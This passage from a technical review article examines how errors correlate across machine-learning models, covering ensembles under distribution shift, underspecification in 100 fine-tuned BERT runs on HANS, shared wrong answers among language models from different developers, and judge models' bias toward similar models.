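At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its confidence was off by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for the ensemble. Good calibration on familiar images was therefore a poor guide to calibration on badly corrupted ones. The ensemble's calibration also got worse, with about three and a half times as much error at the upper quartile as at the lower one. Most of the gain from ensembling came from the first five members, although ensembles of up to 50 did somewhat better.

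Ensembles didn't always score best. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, had the best Brier scores under a large shift but the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. On data about clicks on advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries.

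Classifiers trained to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences were tested on a mixture that included 60 kinds absent from the training data. Ensembles again did best, but even when their confidence was at least 90%, they were right less than 65% of the time.

### Does diversity grow or collapse?

Ovadia and colleagues also published Brier scores, which allow a rough estimate of diversity. If a single network is typical of the ensemble's members, the gap between its score and the ensemble's is the diversity. The estimate is rough because the quartiles for the two methods may fall on different corruptions.

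| Brier score | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Gap | 0.078 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| Gap as a share of the single network's score | 32% | 30% | 23% |
| ImageNet, single network | 0.553 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.503 | 0.667 | 0.835 |
| Gap | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.079 |
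| Gap as a share of the single network's score | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Diversity grows with corruption on both data sets. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubles, but the single network's error triples, so the ensemble removes a smaller share of that error. On ImageNet the share removed stays about the same. The error that remains after averaging, which the members in effect have in common, grows a great deal on both data sets.

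Greater diversity might mean that ensembles respond specially to unfamiliar pictures, with members that share training data free to diverge where that data gives no guidance. Abe and colleagues tested this idea with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They used a second split:

ensemble uncertainty = diversity + average uncertainty of the members.

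The uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, so it is 0 for a network that gives 100% to one class. In the cat example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. Adding the diversity of 0.18 gives the ensemble's uncertainty, 0.48.

The researchers compared in-distribution and shifted pictures on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. Diversity was nearly identical on the two groups, whereas it would have been higher on the shifted pictures if ensembles responded specially to unfamiliar ones. On both corrupted pictures and remade test sets, the differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So members differ more after a shift because more pictures leave each of them unsure, and they differ no more than before on pictures where each member is still sure.

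This matters most for confident mistakes. If every member confidently labels a shade of dye as a tumour, the ensemble will be confident too, and its diversity will not reveal the error. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs all the rules that might explain the training data, gives extra variance on shifted inputs. The lack of a special response is therefore a limitation of these ensembles, not a general law.

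### Ensembles against single networks of equal accuracy

An ensemble can beat its members on shifted images simply because it is better on all images. To test whether diversity gives extra protection against shift, Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that had the same in-distribution accuracy. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies, and ensembles of four networks.

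The ensembles lay on the same accuracy line as the single networks. The researchers fitted separate lines to the two groups, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. For example, suppose ensembling raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 95%. By Baek and colleagues' accuracy line for CIFAR-10.1, a remade test set, the ensemble should then be about 87.9% accurate and one member 84.8%. A single network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should also reach about 87.9%. Ensembles of different designs did no better, and the result was much the same for Brier scores and calibration.

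Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a remade version of it. They improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. So one larger network achieved most of the ensemble's gain.

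Ovadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but Abe and colleagues' comparison is the better test of whether diversity itself protects against shift. In Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, a network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one at medium and high corruption. Doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. They designed the comparison to test the effect of size, not to match the ensemble's ID accuracy.

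An ensemble's ID accuracy predicts its accuracy after a shift about as well as a single network's does. However, the study tested only remade test sets, pictures from a similar collection and artificial corruptions. It didn't include tissue slides or wildlife camera images, where ID accuracy is a much weaker predictor.

### When encouraging diversity hurts

If diversity is worth having, one could train the members to differ more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* on 574 ensembles with six network designs. They trained the members together and tested four versions of an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised differences between their predictions.

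Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.49% accurate. Moderately encouraging diversity lowered this to 71.10%, and strongly encouraging it lowered accuracy to 70.16%. Slightly discouraging diversity gave 71.37%, about the same as the ordinary ensemble. The pattern on CIFAR-10.1 was the same as on CIFAR-10.

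This happens because large networks are right and confident on most pictures. Suppose two members both give 95% to the right one of two classes, so the ensemble's Brier score is 0.005. To make them differ, training lowers one member's probability to 55%. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.08, but the members' average score worsens from 0.005 to 0.205, and the ensemble's score worsens to 0.125. The extra term would help if it acted only on pictures that the ensemble gets wrong, but during training nobody knows which test pictures those will be. Abe and colleagues found that the term raised diversity mostly on pictures that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

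Combining networks of different designs gives some diversity without making the members worse. Among more than a thousand ensembles of four networks, those that mixed designs did slightly better than those that used one design and had equally good members. Using better members helped far more, even though better networks made more similar predictions. This held on CINIC-10 and corrupted ImageNet images as well as on in-distribution data.

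That advice suits someone who wants the most accurate average, but it may not suit someone who wants to use one network to catch another's mistakes. The best networks make the fewest mistakes, and they also tend to differ least from one another.

### Which shifted pictures benefit

In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) sorted pictures by how uncertain an ensemble's predictions were. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their probabilities for each test picture. They calculated the *entropy* of this average, which is 0 when the ensemble gives 100% to one class and about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over all ten. A picture's *confusion score* is its mean entropy over training, which can be calculated without labels.

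The average score was 0.357 on the original CIFAR-10 test set, 0.550 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.538 on CIFAR-10.2 and 0.640 on CINIC-10. High-score pictures were more common in the shifted sets and accounted for most of the networks' lost accuracy. ResNet-18 also gained most from ensembling on these pictures. Simpler networks without convolutions gained mostly on low-score pictures, which they hadn't yet learned to classify reliably.

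On the low-score pictures that ResNet-18 got wrong, the networks instead agreed on a wrong answer, such as "ship" for a plane with the sea behind it, or "cat" for a dog with pointy ears. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks make. Some apparent mistakes came from wrong labels, such as cars labelled as trucks.

Şimşek and colleagues also ran 70 small convolutional networks of different widths and looked for pictures that fewer than a third of them got right. These made up 18.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, 32.0% of CIFAR-10.1, 35.0% of CIFAR-10.2 and 43.0% of CINIC-10. Ensembling raised accuracy on every test set as a whole but lowered it on these pictures, because the networks that were wrong outvoted those that were right. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, too, adding versions makes a vote worse on inputs that most versions fail on. The drop is partly a result of how the researchers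 chose the pictures, since a picture that most networks get wrong is also one that most votes get wrong. The larger share of such pictures in the other three test sets is more informative.

The confusion score can also stand in for the difficulty function, which is usually impractical to measure. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on low-score pictures and 60% accurate on high-score ones. If 20% of ID pictures have high scores, its ID accuracy is 88%. If 45% of shifted pictures have high scores, its predicted accuracy is about 79%. Şimşek and colleagues did this with 40 score groups instead of two. Their predictions were good for CIFAR-10.1 and worse for CINIC-10, which they attribute to the many wrong labels in CINIC-10. The method assumes that pictures with equal scores are equally hard before and after the shift, so it misses any increase in confident mistakes.

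### Training networks to disagree on shifted pictures

Encouraging diversity on familiar pictures does damage because the members are already right on most of them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, instead train networks to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on shifted ones. The first network trains in the ordinary way. The second then minimises

error on labelled training pictures + α × agreement with the first network on unlabelled shifted pictures,

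where α sets how much disagreement counts. For two classes, the agreement term is −ln(q), where *q* is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both give 90% to "crane", *q* is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives only 10%, *q* is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

The aim is to make the second network learn a different feature from the first. Suppose the first recognises a crowned crane by its crest and also classifies a porcupine as a crane, because its quills look like the crest. To disagree about the porcupine, the second network has to use something other than the crest, such as the crane's beak or red throat. Both networks can still classify the training pictures correctly.

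Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use a similar method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They first train several networks to fit the labelled data while making the networks' predictions on unlabelled shifted data as statistically independent of one another as possible. They then use a few labels from the shifted data to choose among the networks.

The labels are needed because disagreement doesn't show which network is right. In a two-class task, two networks that disagree on every shifted picture are never both wrong, but averaging their outputs gives no useful answer. If one is right on 95% of the pictures, the other is right on 5%. A single label would identify the better network 95% of the time, and the majority of three labels would do so 99% of the time.

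Pagliardini and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that their method leads networks to use different features. They report that it reduced reliance on misleading features and improved performance on shifted data in several experiments. Lee, Yao and Finn report substantially better performance on data that many different rules fit equally well.

However, the methods require a lot of information about the shift. Both use unlabelled examples of the shifted data, and Pagliardini and colleagues also assume that a single rule is best on both the familiar and the shifted data. Without that assumption, a network that fits the training data and disagrees with the first may be wrong in another way. Even with it, disagreement can make the second network less accurate when the shift is mild. If the first network is still right on 90% of the shifted pictures in a two-class task, a second one that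 disagreed on all of them would be right on only 10%.

Training networks to disagree would also mean that their disagreement is no longer a guide to their accuracy. ALine relies on networks disagreeing more as they become less accurate, but these networks disagree because the training rewards it.

A developer can collect unlabelled scans from a new hospital before using a model there, but for a situation that hasn't happened yet, artificial examples are one substitute. In a toy problem, Pagliardini and colleagues made shifted inputs by altering existing ones to mislead the first network. The second network then learned a different boundary between the classes, but it may not differ in the right way on real inputs.

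## One hundred copies of BERT that agree on the test and part on new sentences

Saxena and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of one foundation model often still agree after a shift, even though their accuracy has dropped. But agreement can also break down. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data. The copies performed almost identically on the usual test, but on some very simple new sentences a few did fairly well and others got almost everything wrong.

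### One recipe, one hundred runs

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its task was *natural language inference*, which means reading two sentences and deciding whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and made three passes through the data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

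On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526, though some of those 526 are arguably mislabeled.

Each run gets about 16% of the pairs wrong, and two runs disagree on 6.9%. Even if one of the two were right in every disagreement, both would be wrong on about 12.5% of the pairs, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. Kappa is therefore at least about 0.74.

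The new sentences came from HANS, a test set that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to test whether models use grammar or shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In the MNLI training data, this shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong answer for 261. It is therefore right 89% of the time when it applies, which is better than BERT's accuracy on the whole task. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model can learn to handle those separately and keep the shortcut for everything else.

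Here is a pair on which the shortcut fails:

- First sentence: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Second sentence: The lawyer visited the doctor.

A model that has learned the overlap rule answers "entailment" because the words are the same. It ignores who visited whom.

HANS has 30 sentence patterns with 1,000 examples each. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the patterns and the wrong answer on the rest. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one answer, so guessing would score 50%. Every run scored at least 93% on the patterns where the overlap rule gives the right answer, but scores ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28%, on those where it gives the wrong answer. The table shows the results for each of the five patterns where the overlap rule is wrong.

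| First sentence | Second sentence | Accuracy of the 100 runs | Average accuracy | Average pair both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% to 66% | 19% | at least 65% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% to 76% | 41% | at least 35% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% to 67% | 33% | at least 45% |
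| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% to 72% | 45% | at least 30% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% to 4% | 1% | at least 98% |

The last column follows from Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programs and isn't in the paper. The argument applies equally well to training runs. On average, two runs from the same recipe fail together at least as often as they would if their errors were independent.

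On the swapped sentences in the first row, the worst run got nothing right and the best got 66%, so those two runs agreed on 34% of the sentences. That disagreement can be seen without labels. The passive sentences in the last row are more worrying. Any two runs agree on at least 92% of them, and the average pair agrees on at least 98%, more than on MNLI, yet the average accuracy is 1%. Someone who estimated accuracy from agreement would conclude that the models did better on these sentences than on MNLI.

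### Underspecification

The runs probably differ so much because of underspecification. As with the tissue slides, several rules do about equally well on the familiar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found evidence of the problem in every application they examined.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine that difference but not β or D. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second.

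D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. If a misleading feature improves in-distribution accuracy, every well-trained model will use it, and identically trained models should all show the same defect. If the training data don't determine which features a model uses, the models will differ. The HANS results seem to show both problems. All 100 runs failed on the passive sentences, but whether a run could handle swapped subjects and objects depended largely on chance.

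They tested production-grade systems by retraining each one several times and comparing the results on *stress tests*, which check for a particular behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover. For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained starting point. ObjectNet, one of the stress tests, shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

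| | ImageNet test | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: accuracy | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-50: agreement between two copies | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50: both give the same wrong answer | 8% to 16% | 23% to 49% |
| BiT: accuracy | 86.2% | 52.0% |
| BiT: agreement between two copies | 93.6% | 74.7% |
| BiT: both give the same wrong answer | 7% to 11% | 23% to 35% |

The rows on wrong answers follow from the other two. Two ResNet-50s can both be right on at most 25.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, so if they agree on 49.1%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23%. The copies disagreed about three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and they also made more identical mistakes. Part of the increase in disagreement comes from the choice of objects. ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes, and the ResNet-50s already disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures in those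 classes.

For their medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a system that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. They used data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and five seeds for each of three network designs. The versions scored about the same on ordinary test records. The researchers then altered the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have little effect on a model that tracks the state of the kidneys, but they do affect one that has learned when hospitals order tests.

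Within each six-hour period of the day, the gap between the best and worst versions grew modestly, from about 1.2 points to about 1.8. The individual decisions differed far more. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one network changed 1,400 decisions from "at risk" to "not at risk". A second network, identical except for its seed, changed 1,206. Only 423 decisions changed in both networks.

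Ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs showed a similar pattern. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two networks whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well on the familiar cameras differed clearly in this respect on the new one.

### How this fits with the agreement line

Baek and colleagues found that agreement before a shift predicts agreement after it, but that isn't true of these copies of BERT. The two results are compatible because they concern different collections of models and different kinds of new data.

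An agreement line needs models that differ on ID data. Baek and colleagues used networks of many designs, from poor to excellent, and their lines run through that whole range. The 100 BERTs form 4,950 pairs, but they were all trained the same way and the pairs lie at nearly the same place on the ID axis, so differences on the new sentences can only spread them vertically. Teney and colleagues' networks also formed a vertical line when the plot included only those trained for the same length of time.

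The remaining differences in ID accuracy are mostly noise. Since two runs disagree on 6.9% of the MNLI pairs, 100 equally good runs would spread over almost a point of accuracy by chance, and the actual spread was 1.2 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows this more directly. After BERT was fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the top 15% of seeds on one set of held-out examples beat the average by only 0.09% on another. Seeds can differ more on other tasks, though. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of about 18 across five seeds on one standard language task, which is a standard deviation of about 4 points.

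HANS also isolates a single rule. The 1,000 swapped sentences all test the same ability, so they are closer to one question asked 1,000 times. A new hospital or a foggy day changes many things at once, and a model's gains on some inputs offset its losses on others. If the swapped sentences made up 1% of a more ordinary collection of new text, the best and worst runs would differ by about 0.7 points overall, and their accuracies would probably look unremarkable on a plot.

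Finally, HANS consists of sentences chosen because the shortcut was expected to fail on them. Miller and colleagues' proof of the accuracy line assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the models, and a test that targets a suspected weakness violates that assumption. HANS is therefore a poor guide to average accuracy on new text, though it is a good guide to what the models learned. Its sentences are ordinary, and any reader of English can tell who visited whom.

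### Dependence measured too high

On the swapped sentences, the best run would catch 66% of the worst run's errors, so for some pairs a second run is a useful check on the first. An engineer who looked only at MNLI, where kappa between two runs is at least 0.74, would conclude that the second run is almost useless.

McCoy and colleagues give pairwise agreement only for MNLI, but the table above allows a rough estimate of how far kappa fell on the new sentences. If the sentences within each pattern are equally hard, difficulty varies only between the five patterns, and Eckhardt and Lee's model gives an average kappa of about 0.13. The true figure is probably higher, because some verbs or nouns may be harder than others. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models, so anyone could measure it.

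Even at a kappa of 0.13, the runs would be worse backups for one another on these sentences than on MNLI, because they were wrong together more often. On average, two runs were both wrong on at most 16% of the MNLI examples and at least 54% of these sentences. Their errors became less dependent mainly because there were so many more of them and because chance largely determined which runs made them.

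The opposite happened with Geirhos and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, which looked nearly independent on stylised pictures but not on silhouettes. A measurement of dependence can therefore be too low or too high for a new kind of input, and the measurement alone isn't enough to tell which.

Training many copies and keeping the one that does best on a stress test works for the weakness that test covers. On heavily pixelated ImageNet pictures, the best single ResNet-50 beat the average of all 50. But D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between stress tests of language models, and HANS scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on most of the others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether seeds that do well on one test set also do well on another, measuring how often a classifier's answer provably survives small changes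 to the picture. The correlation between two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but fell as low as 31.1% for the Mars Frost data set.

### Larger and newer models

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. They also varied the pretraining seed, making five pretrained models and fine-tuning each one 20 times. All 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both affected the HANS scores.

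Larger models and longer training improve accuracy on HANS. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), BERT-large averaged 72% on the whole of HANS and BERT-base, the smaller version, averaged 54%. With a different training program, BERT-base reached 69%, although its MNLI accuracy was almost the same (84.0% compared with 83.7%). *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes, instead of the usual three, raises HANS scores significantly. So some of the failures come from a particular training setup, and a developer who looked only at MNLI accuracy would have had no reason to change it.

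There is little evidence from models of current size. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning such models is expensive. In the most thorough recent study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text was about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two.

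The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and the median model was 89% accurate on new questions of the familiar kind, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised well. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for borderline models. McCoy and colleagues had kept the pretrained model fixed and still found large differences between fine-tuning runs, so how much each seed matters presumably depends on the task.

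Yang and Park also used Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. They taught the models separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. The larger size is only slightly bigger than BERT-large, and Yang and Park say they don't know whether this variation persists in much bigger models.

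In one experiment, Yang and Park took a model that generalised well and one that generalised badly, and trained the bad one to copy the good one's predictions on ordinary text. The two models' top predictions for the next piece of text then matched 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but the bad model's accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at about 7%. When they instead trained it to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities, its accuracy rose to about 28%.

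## Errors that language models from different developers share

The 100 copies of BERT were trained the same way, so it is unsurprising that they shared most of their errors on the ordinary test. People who want a second opinion on a language model's answer usually ask a model from another company, hoping that different training will produce different mistakes. Several large comparisons since 2025 have tested whether it does. Most use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two wrong answers match.

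### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues took most of their data from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. The average matching rates on the two leaderboards were the 42% and 60% mentioned earlier. Wrong answers matched more often than random choice would produce in every pair of models from Hugging Face and in 97.5% of pairs from HELM.

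They then used a regression to estimate how the matching rate depends on the models. The table shows the rates it predicts for several kinds of pair. "Accurate" means one standard deviation above average accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company (and same base architecture, for Hugging Face) | 54% | 62% |
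| Different companies, both accurate | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, choosing two models from different companies instead of the same one lowers the rate at which their wrong answers match by only about 2 points, leaving it 27 points above chance. Accuracy has a much larger effect on HELM, where more accurate models share more wrong answers, so picking the best model from each of two companies gives a pair whose wrong answers match unusually often.

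The most unusual pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with ones they made themselves. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, with no clear difference for models from the same company. In a simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of that 20% were presumably weak applicants whom any good method would reject.

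### Adding probabilities to kappa

Besides counting different wrong answers as overlap, kappa ignores how sure each model was. Goel and colleagues changed both in a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the form of kappa,

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

but redefines the two quantities. For observed agreement, take each option of a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give it, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The other quantity is

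chance agreement = p̄1·p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2) × average of 1/(n − 1),

where p̄1 and p̄2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option and *n* is the number of options. The last factor is the chance of matching when both pick a wrong option at random.

The earlier pair of 90% accurate models share 40 errors in 1,000 questions. If the questions have four options and each model always puts all its probability on one, kappa is still 0.33 whether or not the models choose the same wrong answers. CAPA is 0.36 if they choose the same wrong answer on all 40 shared errors and 0.14 if they never do. With only two options, CAPA equals kappa for fully confident models.

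Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it partly measures confidence. Suppose two identical models give 60% to the right option and 40% to the same wrong one on every question. Their CAPA is only 0.18, because two random draws from those probabilities would often differ.

For their best-known result, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had clearly higher CAPA on both MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering 14 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. This also held within individual subjects. If more accurate models are also more confident, that alone would raise their CAPA. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures, and Kim and colleagues' matching rate, which uses no probabilities, also rises with accuracy. The trend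 is probably real, though CAPA may exaggerate its size.

### When one model grades or trains another

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between models affects grading. They had nine models judge the written answers that up to 39 models gave to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without showing the judges the right answers. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

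Judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, since models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate too. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Regressions imply that, at the same accuracy, a model whose similarity to the judge is 0.1 higher on the CAPA measure scores about 4 to 12 points higher. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

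Goel and colleagues found that when small models labeled examples to train larger ones, the larger models improved most on tasks where the two were least alike. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 two-answer tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. The average gain is somewhat inflated because Goel and colleagues had dropped three weaker teachers whose labels made the student worse on some tasks.

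### How much comes from the questions

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs written separately fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models might share errors for the same reason, and some of the difficulty may come from badly made questions.

In an early example from image classification, Meding and colleagues (2021) found in *Trivial or impossible* that every network they examined classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet test images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly, even after allowing for label errors. This held across designs and training methods, and clear differences between networks appeared only after they removed both groups of images. People could predict which images would fall into the two groups with 81.4% accuracy.

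These two groups of images alone could produce a high kappa. If two networks are each 75% accurate and err independently on the remaining 42.5% of the images, they will still both be right or both be wrong on about 82% of all images, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Mania and colleagues measured a kappa of roughly 0.6 between ImageNet classifiers, so most of the dependence they found may come from images in these two groups.

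Multiple-choice tests can make questions that every language model gets wrong seem rarer than they are, because some models may guess the right option. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong only 1.3% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) asked graduate-level multiple-choice science questions without the options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7%. A panel of five language models graded the answers, so errors that the graders share may affect the figure.

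Chen also ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. Pairwise measurements therefore understated how often all the models failed together. A wrong answer key or a grading program that rejects a valid way of writing the answer would produce this excess. Errors in Chen's first grading program changed one model's accuracy by 26 points, and Chen had to regrade every answer.

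Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions. Two strong models answer all of these correctly, so the grader marks both wrong with matching answers. Both models also make real errors on another 5% of questions and give the same answer on half of those. Their answers then match on 69% of the questions where both are marked wrong. Two weak models both answer correctly on only a third of the questions with wrong keys, or 1% of all questions. Both make real errors on another 39% and again give the same answer on half of those, so their answers match on 51% of the questions where both are marked wrong. The strong pair looks more alike even though both pairs match equally often on their real errors. The earlier finding from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, that six of seven questions with a near-unanimous wrong answer were themselves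 flawed, suggests that this effect is largest where agreement is strongest.

Well-made questions can also lead models to share errors, because a good wrong option tempts someone who half understands the subject. In *ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of analogies in several languages, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 chose wrong options that nearly fitted 16.2 percentage points more often than unrelated ones. The smallest version, with 270 million parameters, showed no preference. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026), which covers 189 models and 31,554 questions, likewise reports that a model's choice of wrong option carries substantial information about its ability. Two models of similar ability may therefore choose the same wrong option without having learned it from a common source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this effect from other causes.

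Models can also share a habit that is unrelated to the content of the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 exam questions to 24 models four times, moving the options to new letters each time. Ali then looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than one skill level per model and one difficulty per question would explain. Membership in the largest group followed the letter of the correct answer and changed when that letter changed. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

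When Ali counted a question as right only if the model got it right in all four answer positions, little dependence between the models' errors remained beyond what question difficulty explained. What remained was borderline significant, and it disappeared after Ali removed one model from each of two pairs of near-copies, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that difficulty caused most of the dependence in which questions these 24 models got wrong. But the test could have missed a good deal of other dependence. In a simulation, it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time, and it did not measure which wrong options the models chose.

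The difficulty of a question does not rule out shared training data as the cause of a shared error. A question may be hard for every model because the texts they all learned from contain the wrong answer.

Forecasters' errors can also match when nobody has made a mistake. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 60% chance, they will miss by the same amount whether or not it happens. Some of the 0.77 correlation between models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* must come from this kind of luck. But human forecasters face the same luck, and the typical correlation between their errors is only 0.1 to 0.3 according to the same paper, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the correlation between models.

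### Shared text, copied outputs and similar training

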